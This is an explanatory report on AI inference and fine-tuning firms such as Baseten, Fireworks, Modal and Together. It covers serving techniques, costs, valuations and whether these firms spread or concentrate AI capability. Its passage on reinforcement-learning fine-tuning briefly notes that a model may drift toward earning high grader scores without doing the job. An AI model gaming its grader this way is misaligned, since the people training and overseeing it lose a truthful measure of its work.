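# Inference and fine-tuning firms: do they spread or concentrate AI capability, and what do they do to safety?

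## What inference and fine-tuning firms do

Inference and fine-tuning firms mostly run AI models that other companies have trained. A developer such as DeepSeek or Moonshot AI trains a model and publishes its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. A firm such as Baseten, Fireworks AI, Together AI or Modal loads the weights onto rented chips and sells the output. Running a trained model is called inference. The firms also fine-tune models, which means training them a little further on a customer's own data, and then run the result. Customers often pay by the token, which is a word or part of a word.

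The industry is young. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 inference providers early in 2025 and 90 late that year. Modal has since passed a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $1 billion, according to *Modal crosses $1B in Annualized Run Rate and raises $750M Series D* (Bernhardsson, 2026). Baseten reportedly raised $3 billion in December 2026 (*AI Inference Startup Baseten Raises $3 Billion*, PYMNTS, 2026).

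Inference and fine-tuning firms make other companies' models cheaper to run and easier to change, which could spread power over AI or concentrate it. In SVDaily's *Fireworks Explodes With $1.5 Billion Round* (2026), Lin Qiao, who heads Fireworks, describes one future in which a few laboratories own intelligence and everyone else rents it, and another in which every company builds its own. She places Fireworks in the second. But its business can also be seen as concentrating power, since Fireworks leases its chips, has Nvidia as an investor, and tunes models whose developers may one day stop publishing them.

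### From chip to application

Chip makers are at the bottom of the supply chain. Nvidia sells graphics processors (GPUs), and Cerebras designs chips specifically for inference. Cloud companies buy chips in bulk and rent them out. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the largest, and newer firms such as Lambda and Crusoe also own their hardware. Baseten, Fireworks and Modal only lease hardware, according to Newcomer's *Booming AI Revenues Boost Inference Startups to Decacorn Status*. Baseten uses 20 clouds, according to Mint's *The $13 Billion AI Startup Betting on Cheaper Alternatives to OpenAI, Anthropic*.

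The next firms in the chain are the model developers, which differ in whether they publish their models' weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their main models, so customers can reach those models only through the developer or a cloud it has chosen. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Meta (with its Llama models) have published weights, and anyone with enough hardware may serve them. The difference shows on OpenRouter, the leading aggregator, which gives software developers a single interface to hundreds of models and passes each request on to a provider. Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure*, an essay by an investor in companies that trade computing capacity, found eighteen sellers quoting prices there for one open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. By default, OpenRouter weights providers by the inverse square of price, so a provider that halves its price gets four times the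 weight.

At the top stand the applications: the code editor Cursor, the legal assistant Harvey, the note-taking service Notion.

Several companies hold more than one of these positions. Google trains models, runs a cloud and sells Anthropic's models on it. Microsoft also develops models, and its cloud offers OpenAI's and, more recently, Anthropic's. Cerebras makes chips and sells inference on them. Nvidia publishes its own open models, the Nemotron family, and contributes code to the free software that runs other developers' models. It also reportedly put $150 million into Baseten's January 2026 funding round (SiliconANGLE, *AI inference startup Baseten hits $5B valuation in $300M round*, 2026). Counting the firms at any one link therefore overstates how many independent parties there are.

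### One request through a server

Suppose a programmer asks a model to rewrite a function. The code editor sends the instruction along with the surrounding code, say 20,000 tokens. The model has 35 billion weights in 64 layers, stored at one byte per weight.

The server first reads the prompt, a stage called prefill. It already has every token of the prompt, so it can process them all together, and its speed is limited by how fast the chip can calculate. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which it uses when later tokens attend to earlier ones. The server stores these lists in an attention cache to avoid recomputing them. With 64 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, at two bytes a number, the cache takes 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes per token, or about 5.2 gigabytes for the whole prompt.

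Keeping that cache after sending the reply saves a lot of computation, because the programmer's next request will begin with almost the same text. Galaxy reports that coding agents reuse 85 to 97% of their prompts this way, and that going from no reuse to 90% cuts the GPU bill roughly tenfold. The saving is that large only when nearly all the work is processing the prompt, so a one-line request for a long essay would save almost nothing. The technique uses memory but doesn't reduce quality, because the stored numbers are the same ones the server would otherwise recompute.

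The server then generates the reply one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. This stage, called decoding, is limited by memory bandwidth, because the chip has to fetch all the weights in use for every new token. Nvidia's H100 can fetch about 3.5 terabytes a second, so fetching 35 gigabytes of weights takes about 10 milliseconds. At that rate, a single user can get at most about 100 tokens a second, while most of the chip's arithmetic units sit idle.

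Batching means computing the next token for many users in the same pass. One fetch of the weights serves them all, so hardware that gives one user 100 tokens a second could in principle give 32 users a total of 3,200. The memory needed for users' caches limits the size of a batch. Thirty-two programmers with 20,000-token prompts need 168 gigabytes for their caches alone, about twice the memory of an H100. Larger batches also make each user wait longer, so faster service costs more. Galaxy gives the price of one model on the same hardware as $0.56 per million tokens at 50 tokens a second and $4 at 125. Batching does not change the weights, but small rounding differences between batches can make the same prompt yield a slightly different answer.

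Reading a prompt and generating a reply strain different parts of the chip, so large operators often run them on separate pools of machines. The usual gain is 10 to 30%, according to Galaxy, and up to 4.4 times per GPU for very large models on hardware built for them. Most of these models are mixtures of experts, which are networks divided into many blocks. Each token passes through a few blocks, so only 3 to 5% of the weights are active per token. DeepSeek spreads the blocks over units of 32 GPUs for prompts and 144 for generation, which leaves each GPU more memory for larger batches.

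Quantisation eases the memory bottleneck by storing each weight in fewer bits. Going from eight bits to four halves the fetch time in the example to 5 milliseconds. In production the gain is 1.8 times, according to Galaxy, slightly below the theoretical two. Quantisation also reduces the quality of the model's output. Eight bits can distinguish 256 values but four bits only 16, so the provider rounds every weight to one of 16 levels (within small blocks that share a scale), and the errors accumulate through the layers. How much they matter varies with the model and the task, and a developer who trained the model for low precision will already have prevented most of the loss.

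Speculative decoding speeds up generation because a large model can check tokens faster than it can write them. A small, quick model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft in one pass, as it would process a prompt. If the small model gave a drafted token x probability q(x) and the large model gives it p(x), the server keeps x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). If it rejects x, it draws a replacement from the large model's excess, max(0, p − q), rescaled to sum to one. A given token is therefore drafted and kept with probability min(p(x), q(x)), and drawn as a replacement with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x)). These add up to p(x), so the output has the same distribution as the large model's own, with no loss of quality. A provider can gain more speed with a laxer acceptance rule, but the output is then no longer guaranteed to match that distribution.

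How much it saves depends on how often the large model accepts the drafted tokens. If each token has the same independent chance *a* of acceptance and the draft is *k* tokens long, one pass of the large model yields on average (1 − *a*^(*k*+1))/(1 − *a*) tokens. With *k* = 4, that is 3.4 tokens when *a* is 0.8 and 1.9 when *a* is 0.5. A draft model fitted to the traffic therefore saves more. Baseten trains draft components for each customer, and Together AI built a system whose draft models keep learning from live requests.

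According to Observer's *Lin Qiao’s Fireworks AI Bets on Specialized Models Over General A.I. Hype* (2026), Fireworks's speculative decoding lets Cursor's editor deliver suggestions up to 13 times faster than traditional setups. Each pass of the main model can yield at most one more token than was drafted, so a thirteenfold gain from this technique alone would need drafts of a dozen tokens that are nearly always accepted. Editing existing code is close to the best case for the technique, since most of the new text repeats the old.

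### Changing a model

In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest kind, the customer supplies example prompts with the answers the model should give, and training adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. Full fine-tuning changes all 35 billion weights of the example model, so the provider has to store and serve a second complete copy.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids making a second full copy of the model. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W is 5,120 by 5,120, it has 26,214,400 numbers. At rank 16, B is 5,120 by 16 and A is 16 by 5,120, so together they have 163,840 numbers, or 0.6% as many. Adapting two such matrices in each of the model's 64 layers means training 20,971,520 parameters, about 0.06% of the model. At two bytes per parameter, the adapter takes up 42 megabytes, compared with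 35 gigabytes for the base model.

Adapters' small size matters commercially because a provider can load the base model once, keep many customers' adapters ready and swap them as requests arrive. Most customer fine-tunes are adapters, according to Galaxy. But a low-rank change can make only some of the changes that full training could, and it tends to suit a new style or a narrow task better than a large body of new knowledge.

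In reinforcement learning, the customer supplies tasks and a grader instead of example answers. The grader may be a set of software tests, a rule or another model. The model attempts each task many times, the grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Applied Compute, whose founders worked on Codex and o1 at OpenAI, sells agents trained in this way, and Modal's *Scaling reinforcement learning at Applied Compute* (2026) lists DoorDash, Cognition and Mercor among its customers. DoorDash got a model for signing up merchants, and Cognition got an agent that catches bugs. daily.dev's *Scaling reinforcement learning at Applied Compute* explains that the attempts come in bursts and mostly need ordinary processors, the grading runs in parallel on a very large scale, and the model itself needs GPUs. The grader is the weak point,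 because training rewards the score. If an attempt can earn a high score without doing the job, the model will drift towards that.

Reinforcement learning also explains why the same firms sell tuning and inference, since each round requires the model to generate many attempts. Tuning is usually repeated. Qiao told Observer that some Fireworks customers retune weekly, some daily and some every few hours, because their data shift and better base models appear. Fireworks says 95% of its tokens come from specialised models, according to SVDaily. This self-reported figure counts tokens rather than customers, so a few very large customers could account for much of it while many smaller ones use the models unmodified.

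### Products and buyers

The easiest product to buy is shared access, where the provider runs a popular open model for many customers and charges each of them for the tokens they use. Baseten advertises that customers can switch from a closed model to an open one on its *Model APIs* by changing a web address, since the service accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Fireworks offers more than 200 models on similar terms and supports major new releases within hours. Fal offers shared access to over 1,000 models for images, video and audio.

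A customer with steady traffic or its own model may prefer a dedicated deployment, in which the provider reserves GPUs for that customer and manages them. Newcomer places Baseten closer to dedicated deployments and Fireworks closer to interfaces for custom models, though their products now look much alike. Both also sell fine-tuning. Baseten sends its own researchers and engineers to work inside customers' teams, according to its *Announcing our Series F*. Modal sells more general services, including GPUs that start in seconds and "sandboxes", sealed environments in which an agent can run unvetted code.

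Two other kinds of product, model hubs and serving engines, are free. A model hub is a library of weights for download, and Hugging Face runs the best-known one. A serving engine is the software that schedules requests, manages the cache and runs the model on the chip. The two main open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, give anyone with GPUs a respectable version of the techniques described above. Red Hat pays vLLM's core maintainers, Galaxy notes, and Nvidia contributes to both engines. Commercial providers write faster components of their own. According to Galaxy, Fireworks has a custom attention program that serves identical weights four times faster than unmodified vLLM. Such leads tend to be short because developers add the methods to the free engines.

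The big clouds compete with these firms through managed services such as Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's AI Foundry and Google's Vertex AI. Maheshwari argues in *The Inference Market Map* that the clouds' advantage comes less from price or speed than from already holding customers' data, and puts the number of enterprises running Anthropic's Claude on Bedrock in April 2026 at over 100,000. Cerebras and Groq compete on speed, using hardware built for quick replies.

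Application companies are the most visible buyers. Baseten lists Cursor, Notion, Harvey, HubSpot and the medical services OpenEvidence and Abridge as customers. Fireworks has Uber and Shopify, as well as Cursor and Harvey. This overlap suggests that large buyers split their work between providers. Modal's customers include Runway, which generates video, and Physical Intelligence, which trains robots.

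Model developers are customers too, or make deals that amount to much the same thing. Some open-weight developers give chosen providers the weights before releasing them free to the public, in return for 15 to 30% of all the revenue the provider ever earns from shared access to that model. According to Galaxy, the provider gets a head start of about ten days to tune its software and plan capacity.

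Smaller developers with closed models need more help. Baseten says that to sell access, they must check who is calling, issue keys, limit use, meter tokens and bill for them, which takes months of engineering unrelated to research. Baseten's Frontier Gateway handles this for them, running the models on Baseten's machines under the developer's own web address. Poolside was one of its first users. Baseten later launched a programme with 15 partners that puts such models in its public catalogue.

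### What the frontier laboratories build and what they buy

The laboratories with the strongest closed models buy chips, power and data-centre space on an enormous scale, but they handle inference and fine-tuning themselves instead of buying those services from firms such as Baseten and Fireworks.

OpenAI is buying hosted hardware from Cerebras and fitting it into a serving system that it regards as its own. In January 2026 it agreed to take 750 megawatts of computing systems to serve its customers, Cerebras (2026) announced. Cerebras will host the machines, adding them in stages through 2028, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). TechInformed notes that the companies did not disclose terms, and the figure of more than $10 billion comes from unnamed sources. OpenAI said it would bring the capacity into "our inference stack in phases",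 as quoted in AiNews' *OpenAI partners with Cerebras to add 750MW of low latency AI compute*. At least one model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, already runs in production on Cerebras chips, according to Sacra's *Cerebras secures multiyear OpenAI inference agreement*.

In June OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, an inference chip designed around OpenAI's plans for its models. Other companies still do much of the work. Broadcom handles the chip's implementation, networking and manufacture, and Celestica works on boards and racks, according to Verdict's *OpenAI partners with Broadcom to launch Jalapeño intelligence chip*. The companies plan a first deployment by the end of 2026, in data centres run with Microsoft and other partners. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the purpose as "designing more of the stack ourselves". The claim that Jalapeño beats current chips on performance per watt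 rests so far on OpenAI's early tests.

Anthropic sells Claude through its own platform and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Demirer and colleagues judge that the laboratories' own services "likely" run on the big clouds' machines, but that the laboratories control the services. On this evidence, the frontier laboratories hardly use independent inference firms to serve their main models. Those firms compete with the laboratories for customers and chips. Tuhin Srivastava, Baseten's chief executive, complained to Mint that OpenAI and Anthropic in effect include their inference infrastructure free with the model.

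### Using, adapting and building

Whether these firms spread capability depends on what "capability" means. In the weakest sense, it means being able to send requests to a strong model and get answers at an affordable price. Every firm described here sells that. Customers of Baseten's catalogue of closed models get only that, because the terms forbid changing the model or extracting its weights.

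Adapting a model is a further power, and it requires either the weights or the consent of whoever holds them. Fireworks, Applied Compute and the reinforcement-learning services offer this adaptation for open models.

Inference firms can help a new developer sell a model it has trained, and can rent it machines for the later stages of training, but the developer must still handle the first and most expensive stage itself. Baseten, which sells services to new laboratories, says the barrier to training models of frontier quality "has collapsed". Demirer and colleagues write that data, computing resources and expertise still limit competition among developers of closed frontier models. Both could be right if Baseten means narrow models for speech or search and the economists mean general ones. The partners in Baseten's catalogue mostly make narrow models.

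A company can easily have some of the three powers without the others. Qiao promises customers intelligence that they own, and a company that has tuned an open model does own something, because it can take the weights to another provider, subject to the licence, and no developer can switch them off. But an adapter of 21 million numbers works only on the base model it was trained for. If the developer of that model keeps its next version closed, the customer still has the old one and everything it added, but cannot make the successor.

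## What it costs to serve a model, and how the firms earn money

An inference provider pays for chips by the hour and earns much of its revenue by the token, so its profit depends on how many tokens it can sell from each hour of chip time. The cost of a million tokens is:

cost = (hourly hardware price × 1,000,000) ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × utilisation)

Tokens per second here means the hardware's maximum output, and utilisation is the share of that capacity used for billable work. Suppose a provider rents eight chips at $3 an hour each, which together can produce 10,000 tokens a second. It pays $24 an hour for up to 36 million tokens, or $0.67 per million. If customers use only 30% of the capacity, the provider still pays $24 an hour, so each million tokens costs it $2.22.

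### Current rents and measured speeds

In November 2026 the median posted rent for an H100 was $3.92 an hour on demand and $3.26 reserved, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. The newer B300 cost $9.32 on demand and $5.02 reserved. Prices vary widely between sellers. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists H100s from $1.49 an hour, while Amazon charges $5.97 for prepaid capacity. Posted prices leave out negotiated contracts, which a firm leasing thousands of chips would normally have. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* combines posted prices with a survey of contracts and puts the H100 at $2.82 an hour.

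GPU rents can rise quickly. On-demand H100s sold out from February to April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, and contract prices rose from $1.45–1.95 in October 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April. Tom Tunguz, a venture investor, cites an index in which the B200's rent rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks that spring.

LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) provides a good public measurement of speed. The team behind the SGLang engine ran DeepSeek-V3 on 12 servers with eight H100s each. With prompts of 2,000 tokens, a server could process 52,300 input tokens a second or generate 22,300 output tokens a second. LMSYS puts the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, which implies a rent of about $2 per chip-hour. At Sarı's reserved median of $3.26, a million output tokens would cost $0.33, and a million input tokens, which separate servers process,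 would cost $0.14. A request with 2,000 tokens in and 500 out would therefore cost about $0.00044, nearly two thirds of it for the prompt. These are best-case figures, since LMSYS kept each group of servers fully supplied with work.

Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports that on 1 March 2025 DeepSeek described how it serves its V3 and R1 models. Over 24 hours, the company processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, according to a copy of the account in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. It used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Each eight-chip server averaged 73,700 input tokens a second (including cached ones) or 14,800 output tokens a second. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the chips cost $0.06 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens.

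Those costs already include idle time. At the stated speeds, processing the day's tokens would take 227 servers a full day, and DeepSeek's stated daily cost of $87,072 covers almost exactly that many. The speeds must therefore be averages over the whole day, including quiet hours.

Software changes the result as much as hardware does. DeepSeek V4 ran poorly on AMD's chips when it came out, but AMD's engineers raised its performance more than a hundredfold in 26 days, according to SemiAnalysis.

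### Why traffic lowers the cost

*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) measures how cost falls as traffic grows. Patil ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on one H100 at Microsoft's list price of $6.98 an hour. Each request had 512 input tokens and called for 256 output tokens.

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Wait for the first token, slowest 1% of requests |
|---|---|---|
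| 1 | $7.60 | 0.05 seconds |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.08 seconds |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.26 seconds |
| 50 | $0.32 | 0.99 seconds |
| 200 | $0.31 | 7.4 seconds |

At one request a second, the chip produced only 4% of the tokens it could have. Nvidia's monitoring tool can still show a chip as busy at that load, so an operator relying on it may not notice the waste. Patil tested without prompt caching or speculative decoding, so a well-tuned service would have lower costs. He is an independent researcher and the paper is a preprint, but the result follows from the formula, and he found the same pattern on older A100 chips.

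Batching explains most of the fall. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a simple model of it. Take a model with N weights of p bytes each, on a chip that fetches B bytes and performs C operations a second. If the chip serves a batch of b users, the chip time per token is the larger of two quantities:

pN ÷ (bB) and 2N ÷ C

The first is the time to fetch the weights, which the whole batch shares. The second is the time for the arithmetic, which takes about two operations per weight for each token. The two are equal when b = pC ÷ (2B). By Erdil's figures, an H100 can read 3.3 terabytes and perform 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, which gives a batch of about 300. For a model with 35 billion one-byte weights and a rent of $3.26 an hour, a million tokens cost $9.60 with one user, $0.96 with ten and $0.03 with 300. Above 300, adding users makes them wait longer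 without lowering the cost. The cost model in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) has the same inverse relation between batch size and cost per token.

Mixture-of-experts models need much more traffic to reach their lowest cost. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 expert blocks, so each block handles one token in 32 on average. To give every block 300 tokens at once, the provider needs a batch of about 9,600. It can get closer to that batch size by spreading the blocks over many chips, as DeepSeek does. LMSYS generated 5.2 times as many tokens per server this way as with a simpler arrangement, and attributes the gain largely to batches four times as large.

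Having many customers also smooths the load. Suppose one customer's demand averages 10 requests a second with a standard deviation of 10. Hardware that covers two standard deviations above the average must handle 30 requests a second, so on average the customer uses a third of it. A hundred such customers whose demand varies independently average 1,000 requests a second, with a standard deviation of 100. Hardware for 1,200 is then enough, so utilisation rises to 83%.

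In practice, peaks in demand tend to coincide because most people work during the day. DeepSeek runs its models on all its servers in the daytime and moves some of them to research and training at night, according to Atlas Cloud. A firm that only serves models has no research of its own to run at night. Together AI sells spare server time at a discount instead. Its batch service costs half the normal price, and customers may wait up to 24 hours for an answer, according to Sacra's *Together AI*.

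### Where the gain runs out

How long customers will wait limits the size of a batch. In Patil's test, the lowest cost came with waits of several seconds, too long for a chat window or a code editor. He therefore required 99% of requests to receive the first token within 0.3 seconds and each later one within 0.05 seconds. The cheapest load that met these limits cost 13 to 91% more than the cheapest load without them, depending on the model.

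Very fast service costs far more per token. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia's GB300 using recorded coding sessions. A million tokens cost $0.008 when each user got 103 tokens a second and $0.11 at 234 tokens a second, nearly 14 times as much for a bit more than twice the speed. The number of simultaneous requests fell from about 415 to about two. The costs are low because SemiAnalysis uses the chip costs of a large cloud company that owns its hardware, and because it counts every token, including cached input.

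Memory is the other main limit, especially for long prompts. If each 20,000-token prompt needs 5.2 gigabytes of cache, an 80-gigabyte H100 can hold the 35-billion-weight model and the caches of only eight users, far short of 300. Adding memory would help only partly, because the chip must fetch each user's cache separately for every new token. Fetching 5.2 gigabytes takes 1.6 milliseconds, which adds $1.44 per million tokens regardless of batch size. Erdil makes the same calculation for Mistral Large 2 with 100,000 tokens of context and gets at least $6.06 per million at a rent of $2. DeepSeek-V3 is designed to compress its cache, so it needs about a sixth as much per token. The cost of serving long prompts therefore depends heavily on the model's design.

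Spreading a model over more chips also loses some efficiency. The chips must exchange data at every layer. In Erdil's fuller model, this traffic grows with the batch, so the best batch for fast service is often smaller than the simple formula suggests. Some expert blocks are also used more than others, and the busiest chip slows the whole group. LMSYS found that this imbalance gets worse as the group grows. DeepSeek keeps extra copies of the most used blocks to reduce the imbalance, but some remains.

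The number of chips needed to serve one model efficiently is large for a small company but modest for a funded one. With 96 chips, LMSYS came within about 7% of the speeds in DeepSeek's published profile, although it simulated some of the conditions. DeepSeek was using about 1,800 chips on average. At $3.26 an hour each, 96 H100s cost about $230,000 a month, which any of the better-known inference firms can afford. Finding enough demand to keep them busy is harder, because the 72 chips that LMSYS used for generation would produce about 17 billion output tokens a day at full speed.

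### Many custom models on one base model

A fully fine-tuned model can't share a batch with other customers' models, because its weights are different. A customer that reserves an H100 for it at $3.26 an hour pays about $2,380 a month. If the customer generates 100 million tokens that month, it pays $23.80 per million, mostly for idle time.

Adapters solve much of this problem. For an input x, the server can compute the original layer's output, Wx, for the whole batch at once and then add each customer's adapter term, B(Ax), which takes very little arithmetic. Suppose a batch contains one request from each of 32 customers, each with a different 42-megabyte adapter. The chip has to fetch 1.3 gigabytes of adapters on top of the 35 gigabytes of shared weights, or about 4% more. With short prompts, a million tokens then cost about $0.31. If the customers had fully tuned models instead, they would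 need 32 separate copies, each running a batch of one at $9.60 per million tokens.

A provider can therefore sell a custom model at close to the price of the base model, even to a customer with little traffic. Training an adapter on ten million tokens of examples would take an hour or two of H100 time, or about $5, by the common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per weight per token. Preparing the examples and testing the result will usually cost much more.

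Sharing works only among customers who use the same base model. If some move to a newer model and others stay, the provider has to run two pools of servers, each half-used. Large customers gain little from sharing, since a customer with 300 simultaneous users can fill a batch alone. Sharing matters most for small customers, who could not otherwise afford a model of their own.

### Who pays for idle chips

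A provider that charges by the token bears the cost of idle chips. Customers pay nothing when they send no requests, which suits a new product with unpredictable traffic. The provider must estimate demand and rent enough chips to meet it.

With hourly charging, the customer pays for chips while they are running, whether or not they are busy, but can shut them down when traffic is low. The provider then bears the cost of the unused chips. With reserved capacity, the customer commits to a number of chips for weeks or years and pays for them throughout, even when they are idle, usually at a lower rate. Sacra reports that Together charges $1.76 to $2.39 an hour for an H100, depending on the length of the commitment.

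Renting chips by the hour is cheaper than buying shared access by the token only if the customer keeps the chips busy enough. The break-even level is the cost per million tokens at full use divided by the price of a million tokens through shared access. In the example with eight chips, a million tokens cost $0.67 at full use, so if shared access costs $1, the chips must be more than 67% busy. Few small companies could manage that, so they tend to buy by the token, while heavy users have a reason to move to their own chips.

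Together has already shifted most of the cost of idle chips to its customers. Sales by the token bring in only 30 to 40% of its revenue, according to Sacra, and most of the rest comes from renting out chips, which customers pay for whether or not they use them.

The provider also has a contract with whoever owns the chips, which may run longer than its contracts with customers. If it leases chips for two years and sells tokens by the minute, it bears the risk that demand or rents will fall. According to SemiAnalysis, contract prices for H100s were $2.65 to $3.30 an hour in late 2023 and $1.45 to $2.00 two years later. A provider still tied to the older price would have struggled to compete with a newcomer paying the lower one. In early 2026 rents rose again, and firms with long leases had the advantage.

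### Valuations and revenue

Investors have raised their valuations of these firms many times over in little more than a year. Baseten was valued at $2.15 billion in September 2025, when its chief executive said revenue had grown more than tenfold in 12 months (Garfinkle, 2025, *Baseten, AI inference unicorn, raises $150 million at $2.15 billion valuation*). In June 2026 it raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of up to $13 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI infrastructure startup Baseten raises $1.5bn at up to $13bn valuation*). PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reported that Baseten's December 2026 round had two parts, one at a valuation of $26 billion and the other at $30 billion.

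Fireworks was worth $4 billion in October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Fireworks AI raises $250M at $4B valuation* (2025). By then it had raised $327 million in total, according to *Fireworks AI Raises $250 Million Series C at $4 Billion Valuation* (2025) by Orrick, the company's law firm. Fireworks' *Announcing our Series D and $1B ARR* reports that nine months later the company raised more than four times that total in one round. Modal's valuation more than tripled in about four months, according to Cadena 3's *Modal Labs busca $750 millones en financiamiento*, which relied on an unnamed source. Modal later confirmed the amount raised.

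In the table, (c) marks a company statement, (p) a press report and (e) a figure from Sacra, an outside research firm.

| Firm and date | Raised | Valuation | Run rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseten, September 2025 | $150 million (p) | $2.15 billion (p) | – | Garfinkle |
| Baseten, January 2026 | $300 million (p) | $5 billion (p) | – | SiliconANGLE |
| Baseten, May 2026 | – | – | $600 million (p) | Newcomer |
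| Baseten, June 2026 | $1.5 billion (p) | up to $13 billion (p) | – | Stanciuc |
| Baseten, December 2026 | $3 billion (p) | $26 billion and $30 billion (p) | three times June's level (c) | PYMNTS |
| Fireworks, October 2025 | $250 million (c) | $4 billion (c) | $250 million (c) | SiliconANGLE, Newcomer |
| Fireworks, May 2026 | – | – | over $800 million (c) | Newcomer |
| Fireworks, July 2026 | $1.505 billion (c) | $17.5 billion (c) | over $1 billion (c) | Fireworks |
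| Together, end of 2025 | – | – | $618 million (e) | Sacra |
| Together, February 2026 | – | – | $1 billion (e) | Sacra |
| Together, July 2026 | $800 million (e) | $8.3 billion (e) | – | Sacra |
| Modal, May 2026 | $355 million (c) | $4.65 billion (p) | over $300 million (c) | Newcomer, Cadena 3 |
| Modal, autumn 2026 | $750 million (c) | $15.75 billion (p) | over $1 billion (c) | Bernhardsson, Cadena 3 |

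Baseten has not published a figure for its latest run rate. If it was still near the reported $600 million in June, a tripling would bring it to about $1.8 billion, but that estimate combines a press figure with the company's own claim about growth. All the run rates can also greatly overstate a firm's revenue over a year, because they may multiply one unusually good month by 12.

Fireworks takes in roughly 7 cents per million tokens, based on a revenue run rate of $1 billion and more than 40 trillion tokens served a day. In a press release, Fireworks (2026) said revenue had risen fivefold in a year, while daily tokens had grown less than threefold, from 15 trillion. Revenue per token therefore rose, even though competition usually pushes token prices down. Customers may have moved to larger models or bought more training and reserved chips. The company doesn't break down its revenue, so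 the average is a poor guide to the price of any one service.

### Thin margins

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the service, which for these firms is mostly chips. None of the four companies has published audited margins. Sacra estimates Together's at about 45%, but says on the same page that Together prices inference at roughly break-even. If Together made no gross profit on sales by the token, it would need a margin of 64 to 75% on chip rental to average 45%, which is hard to believe of a firm that has rented many of its chips from others. One of the two claims is probably out of date. Cadena 3 describes the margins of inference start-ups in general as thin, and attributes this mainly to the cost of buying or renting chips.

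Erdil's calculations for an earlier period, 2024, support the same conclusion. He compared the prices charged by the fastest providers of two Llama models with the cost of renting the chips, and found that the prices were probably less than twice that cost. That would leave a gross margin below 50%, before salaries and research.

By contrast, if DeepSeek had charged R1's prices for every token, it would have earned $562,027 on the day it described, against costs of $87,072. DeepSeek called this a profit margin of 545% because it divided profit by cost; as a share of revenue, the margin is 85%. Actual revenue was lower because, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*, DeepSeek charged less for V3 than for R1, offered its website and app for free, and lowered its prices at night. The calculation also leaves out the cost of developing the models, but it shows how far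 the price of a popular model can exceed the cost of running it. Independent providers find it harder to keep such a gap because several of them sell the same open model and customers can easily switch.

Small changes in rent or utilisation have a large effect on a thin margin. Suppose the provider with eight chips sells tokens at $1.50 per million. At 80% utilisation its gross margin is 44%, and at 60% it is 26%. If rents then rise by 30% and competition keeps the provider from raising its price, the margin falls to 4%.

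Fast growth can lower utilisation, because a provider must have chips before the traffic arrives. Fireworks' run rate grew from $250 million to $800 million in seven months, about 18% a month. If a firm growing at that rate leases chips three months ahead, it has 1.64 times the capacity it currently needs, so 39% of its capacity is idle. Slower growth would improve the margin, unless the firm had already leased chips for growth that never came.

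Competitors that own their chips have lower costs than those that rent them. SemiAnalysis puts the hourly cost of an H200 at $1.22 for a large cloud company that owns it, while Sarı reports a median posted rent of $4.61. A large tenant pays less than the posted rent, but its rent still includes the owner's profit. Better software can make up some of the difference by getting more tokens out of each chip. In Erdil's model, speculative decoding roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at similar cost, and he concludes that providers without it can hardly compete. Once every provider has it, though, the saving mostly goes to customers as lower prices.

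Investors have mostly accepted thin margins in return for growth. Fireworks' valuation in July was about 17 times its run rate, and Modal's in the autumn was about 16 times. One sceptical investor told Newcomer that venture capitalists "are assuming the margin doesn't matter". They could be right if the firms can later sell more profitable services, such as training, or get cheaper chips. Together is building its own data centres to get cheaper chips, and Sacra expects this to improve its margins. But the cost of an owned chip is mostly fixed, so if demand fell, Together would lose more than a firm that rents chips on a short lease.

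## The case that these firms spread capability

Inference providers have thin margins, which means low prices for their customers. People who believe that the industry spreads capability cite those prices. They also argue that because a customer can change an open model, keep the result and take it elsewhere, power over AI moves from a few developers to many companies.

### The people making the case

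Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, has made this case since at least 2023. In *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023), he urged a committee of the US Congress to help many people extend AI to more uses, and not just let a few organisations build more capable models. He now says that power is gathering around closed models, and calls an open model hub "structurally, by definition, a de-concentration platform", according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia’s Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models* (2026). He has an obvious interest, since his hub gains value as more companies use open models, and Nvidia has agreed to buy it for $12.9 billion.

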